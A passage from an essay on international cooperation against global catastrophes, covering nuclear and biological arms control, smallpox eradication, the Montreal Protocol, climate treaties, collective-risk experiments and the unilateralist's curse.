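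Penalties reduce the required chance of detection, which is the best argument for Baruch's position on the veto. If punishment makes being caught worth −2, the required chance falls from 78% to about 58%. But Acheson thought the penalties were useless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the treaty said. He preferred a system that gave other countries clear warning of a violation. His view of the penalties seems right about the Soviet Union, though a smaller country might have feared them.

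Moving in small steps can also help, since each side risks little at a time. This works less well for nuclear weapons, because a country with only a few bombs still has a monopoly if its rival has none. The stages of the Baruch Plan left the largest American concession, giving up that monopoly, until last.

All this assumes that both governments preferred a world without the bomb to one in which both had it, which is doubtful. The United States had demobilised much of its army and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union would have remained at a disadvantage in a disarmed world, because American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb. If either government preferred both sides having the bomb to mutual disarmament, even perfect inspection would not have produced an agreement.

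Historians mostly doubt that agreement was possible in 1946. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway thinks Stalin's later proposals on inspection do not show that he wanted a deal. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They also conclude that by mid-1946, around the time Baruch made his speech, the American administration had lost whatever hope it once had of agreement. They relied mainly on American records, but the Soviet cables fit their conclusion.

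An earlier approach might have had a better chance. In September 1945 the departing secretary of war, Henry Stimson, urged Truman to deal with Moscow directly before distrust grew, but Truman did not. Stalin had ordered his own bomb by then, so the chance of success was probably still small. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on AI tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure, though some want to revive the idea of international control.

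### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty settled for

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, avoided the question of who disarms first. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. All other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they got help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise from the five to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline.

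Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check the members without nuclear weapons but do not own or run their nuclear plants. Each country declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors compare its accounts with what they measure on site. This works well for declared plants but less well for hidden ones. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme through the 1980s while passing its inspections, and the IAEA learned its full extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 the agency has asked countries to accept an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but signing is voluntary.

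A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined.

The promise to disarm has become the main grievance of the countries without nuclear weapons. Members review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers, who resisted serious talks on disarmament. The five had worked together to remove specific commitments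 from the draft, even as they quarrelled about one another's arsenals.

The United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Arms Control Today's *States Gather for 11th NPT Review Conference* (2026) notes that the strikes of June 2025 and the war that began in February 2026 have made it harder to resume inspections. The United States and others answer Iran's complaint by saying that the IAEA's board had already found Iran in breach of its obligations. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors may still conclude that they will not protect it from attack and may help an enemy choose targets. Stalin distrusted Baruch's surveyors for a similar reason.

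### Fewer nuclear states than people expected

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time. Nine have them now: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

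Kennedy was warning about what would happen without new agreements, so his figures were not a simple forecast. A more careful Pentagon memorandum from the month before listed eight countries likely to be able to build a bomb within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. This forecast was fairly good about capability, since most of the eight probably could have built one. Only China, India and Israel did, and the restraint of the other five needs explaining.

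American protection and pressure explain much of why more countries did not build nuclear weapons. Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany were American allies, so they had less need for their own weapons. South Korea and Taiwan had secret programmes and abandoned them after the United States threatened to withdraw support. Sweden, which had no such alliance, spent years preparing to build a bomb but gave up in the 1960s, when its armed forces wanted the money for other things and many voters opposed the bomb. Exporters of nuclear equipment also tightened their rules after India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

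The treaty's own effect is hard to measure, because countries that did not want the bomb were the most willing to sign. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that members were substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though no such correction is perfect. The treaty also strengthened the other influences that held countries back, since it gave the United States a rule to enforce and gave each country some assurance about its neighbours. Sweden, for example, would have found it harder to stop if West Germany had been free to continue.

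### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear ones. This made a treaty easier to reach. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has 189 members but still has no independent body to inspect them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

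The Soviet Union had rejected inspection on its soil, and Western governments accepted a treaty without it because they did not expect anyone to gain much by cheating. A member that suspects another of violating the convention can complain to the Security Council. But the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself there, so the convention had the weakness that Baruch had tried to remove.

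Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an agency created in the early 1970s that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and estimated that about 60,000 people had worked in the whole programme at its peak, at dozens of sites. Some of Alibek's claims about particular projects remain unconfirmed, but the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent more than a decade studying the programme, agree it was the largest any country has had.

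The Soviet government deliberately breached the Biological Weapons Convention and hid this even from most of its own diplomats. Some of those involved believed they were keeping up with a secret American programme. Alibek wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. An inspection system might have corrected this mistake much earlier and made the Soviet programme harder to hide.

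### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. In March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation, and Moscow again blamed contaminated meat.

The United States could not disprove the Soviet explanation. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, studied the case for the CIA and at first found it plausible. Soviet doctors repeated it on a visit to the United States in 1988. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. The samples indicated that the victims had breathed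 in the bacteria.

In May 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said publicly that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson and his colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993, interviewed survivors and victims' relatives, and mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Animals had died further along the same line, which matched the wind on 2 April. Meselson's team published these results in 1994. Alibek attributed the release to workers who had removed a filter and not replaced it.

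The outbreak was therefore an error inside a programme that deliberately violated the convention, but it did not expose the programme. The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with the evidence in 1990. Gorbachev had accepted inspectors at Soviet missile sites, but Biopreparat continued weapons work under his leadership. Historians disagree about how much he knew and whether he could have stopped it.

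Yeltsin promised to end the programme, and in September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to exchange visits. Visitors saw several civilian institutes, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. The American government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### The failed talks of 2001

In 1995, members of the convention began negotiating an agreement to add verification. Under the draft that the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, proposed in spring 2001, countries would declare their vaccine plants, high-security laboratories and defence research. A new organisation would visit some of these at random and investigate complaints.

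On 25 July the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States would not accept this text or any revision of it. The American government argued that a country that cheated carefully could pass the visits, while honest countries would expose their defence research and their companies' trade secrets. Other governments also objected, including several that wanted Western countries to relax export controls. Supporters of the agreement decided not to continue without the United States. In December the Americans proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

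The American argument was partly right. A biological weapons laboratory can be small, needs no rare material like uranium, and uses much the same equipment as a vaccine factory. The convention also does not ban any type of plant in itself. Whether an activity is lawful depends on its purpose, so inspectors would have to infer what the owners intend, which is the problem Oppenheimer's group had tried to avoid.

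But inspectors have found large programmes. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that they had seen weapons work, although their hosts had hidden a good deal. In Iraq, UN inspectors discovered that the country had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 the government admitted that it had made biological weapons. These successes depended on unusual advantages. Pasechnik had told the British where to look, and the inspectors in Iraq had sweeping powers over a defeated country and still took four years. Random visits would have been much weaker and would probably have missed a small laboratory, but they would have made it risky to run anything on the scale of Biopreparat.

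The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is also evidence that inspection can work where civilian and military uses overlap. Its inspectors regularly visit ordinary chemical factories, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria kept part of its arsenal secret.

Inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that help an enemy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare. The problem is smallest when inspectors can check something specific, such as the number of missiles at a base or the amount of uranium in storage, without learning much else. It is much greater in biology, where inspectors may need to see how a laboratory works to judge what it is for.

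Without inspections, governments that comply with the Biological Weapons Convention cannot clear themselves of false accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Most governments thought the accusation was baseless, but there was no standing body of inspectors to examine the laboratories and confirm this with authority.

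Even so, countries have not rushed to acquire biological weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, attributes much of this restraint to the convention. The treaty made such weapons disreputable, and a government that wants them now has to hide them. Their limited military value probably also mattered, as it had for Nixon. A ban without inspectors can therefore restrain governments that have little wish to break it, but this one did not stop the Soviet Union.

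### The talks of 2026

In 2022, members agreed to discuss verification for the first time in 21 years, as one of seven subjects for a working group. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block a result. Iran and Russia have raised the main objections in recent sessions, and in August 2026 the United States questioned wording about legally binding measures.

By the end of the August session the members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). An inspection system is further off than that figure suggests, because the nearly finished passage on verification lists what future discussions might cover and does not create any inspectors. The most concrete proposals are for a scientific advisory body and a scheme to help members with peaceful biology. Members still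 disagree about export controls, as they did in 2001. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a conflict between countries that want easier access to materials and expertise and countries that want to keep the right to refuse it.

The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December in Geneva. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Members will hold a conference to review the convention in 2027. The group's chairman wants that conference to put some decisions into effect at once, because any that need further negotiation may have to wait for the next review in 2032.

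## Two successes of international cooperation: smallpox and the ozone layer

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme, but it also gave vaccine to the campaign that eradicated smallpox. A decade later, it joined the United States and other countries in limiting the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from the Sun's ultraviolet light. Neither threat was likely to cause human extinction, but both required action from nearly every country.

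### Smallpox as a weakest-link problem

Smallpox killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, according to estimates in Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. It was an unusually good candidate for eradication because the virus infected only humans, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and one dose of vaccine protected people for years.

Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, combines epidemiology with game theory. Let R₀ be the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune, each patient infects only (1 − p)R₀ people. The disease dies out when that number falls below 1, so a country has to immunise a fraction of at least

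p = 1 − 1/R₀.

The herd immunity threshold is 83% for polio, which has an R₀ of about 6, and over 91% for measles, which can spread more than twice as easily. Smallpox had an especially low R₀, which made its threshold easier to reach.

Eradicating smallpox required every country where the disease was established to eliminate it. After Botswana did so, smallpox came back from South Africa. Until the last country succeeded, the others had to keep vaccinating, which was expensive and killed a few of every million people vaccinated.

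A weakest-link good can be fairly easy to supply if each country will do its part once it knows that the others will. In Barrett's model of eradication, the last infected country may not be willing, because it counts only its own benefit from eliminating the disease, even though doing so would free the whole world from it. That benefit also shrinks as other countries succeed, because fewer infections arrive from abroad. If eliminating the disease would cost the last country $20 million and save it $10 million, it will not do so alone, even if everyone else would save a billion. The others have to pay or pressure it. Ethiopia, one of the last infected countries, was close to this position. Its form of smallpox killed only about 1 or 2% of patients, and its health ministry was more concerned about malaria.

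### A campaign across Cold War lines

In 1958, the Soviet Union proposed worldwide smallpox eradication at the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), and the Assembly agreed. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it in from neighbouring countries. About 60% of the world's population then lived in areas where smallpox was endemic. But WHO was already committed to eradicating malaria, in a campaign financed largely by the United States, and had little money left for smallpox.

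*Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) traces the growth of the smallpox campaign to negotiations between WHO, its regional offices and national governments that began in the 1950s. This challenges the many accounts that date the serious effort from the mid-1960s, when the United States began supporting a programme in western Africa.

In 1966 the Assembly passed the budget for a larger programme by only two votes. It came to about $50,000 for each country that needed help. The American epidemiologist Donald Henderson took charge. He later recalled that WHO's director-general expected the campaign to fail and wanted an American to take the blame.

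The Soviet Union supplied most of the donated vaccine, more than a billion doses, in a freeze-dried form that survived tropical heat. The United States gave the most money, according to the Center for Global Development, and sent many of the epidemiologists. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, presents this as a precedent for cooperation between the United States and China. Cooperating on smallpox was easier than arms control in that neither superpower had to reveal military secrets or trust the other to disarm. The goodwill had limits. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that the Soviet military was stockpiling smallpox virus as a weapon.

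Henderson's teams at first tried to vaccinate at least 80% of each population. They then found it quicker to search for outbreaks, isolate the patients and vaccinate the people around them. A new two-pronged needle made vaccination simpler and used much less vaccine. In 1973 the campaign intensified its work in the five countries where smallpox remained endemic. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the world free of smallpox on 8 May 1980.

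### Why success was not inevitable

The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979. Foreign donors paid $98 million in total and the infected countries paid about $200 million. The United States has been saving an amount equal to its whole contribution every 26 days, according to figures from WHO's official history that Global Policy cites.

Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculated that eradicating smallpox brought the world benefits worth more than 400 times the costs. His earlier estimate was about 90 times. In theory, free riding should not have been a problem. Americans were spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and other precautions against smallpox in the late 1960s, so the United States could have paid for the entire campaign and recovered the money in about two years. Yet during the campaign's first seven years,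 all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

Rich countries contributed little to smallpox eradication, partly because each could hope that another would pay. Politicians also gained little by supporting it, since no domestic lobby campaigned for it. The failure of the malaria campaign had made donors sceptical, which explains their early reluctance, but contributions stayed small even after the smallpox campaign had shown that eradication was feasible.

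Henderson wrote that the smallpox campaign succeeded by "only the narrowest of margins", and Barrett agrees that it very nearly failed. Henderson had spent years asking governments for money, which may have coloured his view. Donors did find emergency funds in the mid-1970s, including a large Swedish contribution for India, so a lack of money might have delayed eradication rather than prevented it. But the delay could have been long. The campaign against polio began in 1988 with a deadline of 2000, and the disease was still circulating 25 years after that deadline.

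### Ozone science and the chemical industry

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in aerosol sprays, refrigerators, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that their stability made them dangerous. CFCs could drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

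1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer, had promised to stop making them if research showed they were harmful, but the industry argued for years that the evidence was too weak. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

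In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research on the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s, a larger loss than anyone had predicted.

DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986. Companies could produce substitutes within about five years, but few customers would buy them while CFCs were cheaper, so regulation would create the market. American producers also expected new restrictions at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. Commercial interest therefore contributed to DuPont's change of position, as did the science, and the change removed a powerful opponent of a treaty.

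Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements that month. The American government supported the treaty without this confirmation. Its Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the United States would gain from cutting its own CFCs even if no other country did, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer.

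### Limits on trade and payments to poorer countries

The original protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Enough countries did so in time for the protocol to start in January 1989.

Members then had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. These rules stopped companies from moving production to a non-member and selling back to members, and gave non-members a reason to join. South Korea, which exported a good deal to members, joined in 1992.

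Poorer countries had ten extra years to make the cuts, but China and India still refused to join the protocol at first. They had caused little of the damage and did not want to buy expensive substitutes from the companies that had. In London in 1990, members created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching. Donor and recipient countries have equal numbers of seats on its committee, and a vote needs a majority of each group. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved projects worth more than $4 billion. Members also agreed in London to phase out CFCs completely, and later brought the rich countries' deadline forward to 1996.

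### When joining starts to pay

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) models how a trade restriction can discourage free riding. In a simplified version with ten identical countries, a country that keeps using CFCs saves 5, while each country that gives them up provides a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. Giving them up therefore leaves a country 3 worse off, whatever the others do. Yet all ten are better off if everyone gives them up (20 each) than if nobody does (5 each).

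Now suppose that trade with each partner is worth 1, and that members and non-members stop trading with each other. If k of the other nine countries have joined, the payoffs are:

- joining: 2(k + 1) + k = 3k + 2
- staying out: 5 + 2k + (9 − k) = 14 + k

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 |
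| 7 | 23 | 21 |
| 9 | 29 | 23 |

A country gains by joining once seven others have joined. Below the tipping point of six, it does better by staying out, so the treaty could fail just because no country wants to join first. The solution is for the treaty to take effect only when it has eight members. The first countries to ratify then risk nothing, since they do not have to give up CFCs or trade until enough others have committed. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Montreal Protocol's minimum number of ratifications this way. They describe a similar tipping point in the MARPOL agreement on oil pollution, under which coastal states could turn away tankers that did not meet the new standard.

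The real pressure on outsiders was weaker than in the example, because the Montreal Protocol restricted trade only in CFCs and related products. Threatening to restrict trade can also backfire if countries retaliate and too few join. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory game in which players voted on whether to link trade to a public good. When one vote was enough to create the link, groups tried it more often but were less likely to succeed than when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point.

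### Results since 1987

Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*, and C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that the ozone layer over Antarctica is beginning to recover. Recovery is slow because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades. The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

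The treaty also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. In E&E News' *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*, the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon says the world would otherwise have been about 2 degrees warmer by the middle of this century. This estimate assumes that CFC use would have kept growing, but some governments would probably have restricted CFCs anyway as the damage became obvious.

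Compliance has been good but not perfect. Russia missed the 1996 deadline. Other members restricted its CFC exports but also helped pay to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect this cheating from abroad, as they can atmospheric nuclear tests, so the treaty did not depend on inspectors finding a hidden factory.

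### Why Kyoto did worse

Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must attract enough countries, make them comply and require substantial cuts in emissions. He thinks the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did none of these. It asked industrialised countries to cut emissions by only about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified it. China and India joined because it did not limit their emissions, and Russia received a larger allowance than it needed.

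Canada ratified the treaty and promised to reduce its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25% above it. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, which a country could avoid by refusing to accept a new target or by leaving the treaty. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization over American steel tariffs. Less than a year before a presidential election, the European Union threatened to retaliate with tariffs on products including Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs.

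The comparison is a little unfair to Kyoto. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could soon sell substitutes, while almost every industry used fossil fuels. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, but a country that cut its carbon emissions alone would bear the whole cost for a small share of the benefit. Trade restrictions would also have been harder to design. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they can't tell from a steel bar how much carbon was emitted in making it. Barrett himself doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate in a general climate treaty. He recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with its own enforcement. Kyoto probably would have done better with penalties, but the same governments were unlikely to accept penalties strong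 enough to matter.

### Games in which groups must avert a disaster

Experiments can isolate some of these incentives. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, they kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it, and the risk was high, moderate or low depending on the version of the game.

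A player who paid an equal share would contribute €20 and keep €20 if the group succeeded. The table compares this with paying nothing in a group that failed.

| Chance of losing everything if the group failed | Groups that succeeded | Expected savings of a player who paid nothing and whose group failed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

At a 10% risk, letting the group fail made financial sense. At 90%, a player who paid an equal share in a successful group kept five times what a player could expect to keep by paying nothing in a failed one. Even so, half of the groups missed the target. The players could see what others had contributed but could not discuss a plan.

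In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten and let them propose a group target and pledge their own contributions, although neither was binding. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. In other versions, a spinning wheel determined the size of the loss, the number of chips needed, or both, after the students had paid.

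| What the players did not know | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss (€10–20) | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100–200 chips) | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference to cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other players each buy 15 chips, almost anyone would spend €6 on the last 15 chips to avoid losing €15.

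When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip in that range reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to the buyer (1% of €15), on top of the €0.05 that every chip paid. An expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group of ten. The group would therefore do best to buy all 200, but each player would rather someone else paid.

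Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when they did not know the threshold. They proposed higher targets, but about four in five contributed less than they had pledged. When they knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and in each of the two failures one person had broken a pledge.

A 2025 article, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports that later experiments have found the same collapse, but that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold at all. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which communication encouraged cooperative players to persist after a poor start but did not change the behaviour of determined free riders.

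The participants were students playing for small sums, with no voters, industries or long-standing rivalries to consider. Still, the experiments point to a serious difficulty for existential risks, because nobody knows how many nuclear weapons would be too many, or how capable an AI system would have to be to be too dangerous. The Montreal Protocol is a hopeful exception. Governments did not know of a precise threshold for ozone loss either, but substitutes, trade restrictions and payments made cooperation worthwhile anyway.

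### What a review of treaties found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 gave enough detail to be combined statistically, and these provided 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

Treaties on trade and finance generally achieved their aims, but the review found no significant benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime affairs or security. Some results pointed towards harm. For example, studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour.

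The reviewers also compared ways of holding governments to their promises. Outside trade and finance, treaties seemed to work better when they included enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

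That advice is stronger than the evidence for it. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, so a treaty with penalties might have worked without them. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Mathieu Poirier, notes that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that effects were largest around the time of signing and that none were found when treaties took legal force. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that penalties are the main reason treaties work, since penalties usually cannot apply before a treaty takes force. The smallpox campaign succeeded through voluntary contributions and a vote at WHO, without penalties.

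The sample is also small and uneven. The statistical results cover 53 of the roughly 250,000 treaties that exist, though *Lessons for COP30* describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. Researchers study treaties that produce convenient data, and an average for environmental treaties can hide a success like the Montreal Protocol. Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there was none, especially when countries with the worst problems may be the most or least likely to join.

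The method provides very little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose that a treaty halves the yearly chance of a nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of fifty years without war rises from about 61% to 78%, so peace is more likely than war either way. Someone who initially thought the treaty had a 50% chance of working should raise that only to about 56% after fifty peaceful years. Researchers also cannot observe the same world without the treaty, and a war might leave nobody alive to study the result. They can measure whether a treaty reduced the number of missiles or the production of a chemical, but they need a separate argument to show how much that reduced the risk of catastrophe.

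## Dangerous biology in many hands

Many university laboratories can alter a virus, whereas only a government can build a nuclear arsenal, and a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. Treaties between states do little about a scientist who believes a dangerous experiment is worth doing, and sometimes nobody outside the scientist's institution has to approve it. The danger grows with the number of people who can act alone, even if they all mean well.

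### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 an Australian grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting. Many other settlers could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of many well-meaning actors decides for everyone.

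Their model has N actors considering the same step. Its true value to the world is V, whoever takes it. Nobody knows V, so each actor estimates it as V plus a random error that is independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, an actor holds back whenever the error is smaller than −V, which has probability F(−V). All N hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that somebody acts is

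P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. Then F(1) is about 0.84.

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards action. The average of the ten actors' estimates would usually be close to −1, but the outcome depends on the highest one.

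The figures assume the errors are independent. Scientists in one field have similar training and read the same papers, so they will often make the same mistake. If their errors were identical, ten actors would be no more dangerous than one. The true risk usually lies between 16% and 82%.

People seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. On the whole, participants acted too often. They often acted when their own information only slightly favoured acting, even though others might have known more. Some held back for fear of being solely responsible for a bad result, and this fear reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

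### Deliberation, caution and deference

One remedy is for the actors to share what they know before anyone decides, but they may not know who the others are and may still disagree afterwards. If the dangerous step is publishing a discovery, discussing it widely may do the same damage.

Someone who cannot consult the others can demand stronger evidence before acting. Careful bidders at auctions do something similar, because the winner is usually the person who most overestimated the prize. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true value V is drawn from a standard normal distribution, two actors should each proceed only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four actors only when it exceeds 1. With four actors and a true value of −1, this cuts the chance that somebody acts by mistake from 50% to about 9%. If the true value is +1, the chance that somebody acts falls only slightly, from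 nearly 100% to 94%.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines how perfectly rational actors would behave. Imagine 15 scientists, any of whom could publish a paper that is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and who each judge which it is correctly 75% of the time. One scientist's choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, and their silence suggests that they think the paper is harmful. But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, no one could infer anything from the silence. The best consistent policy is for each scientist who favours publication to publish with a probability of about 15%. The table compares this policy with two simpler rules.

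| Rule | Chance that a harmful paper appears | Chance that a useful paper appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own judgement | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Each who favours publication acts 15% of the time | 43% | 82% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 98% |

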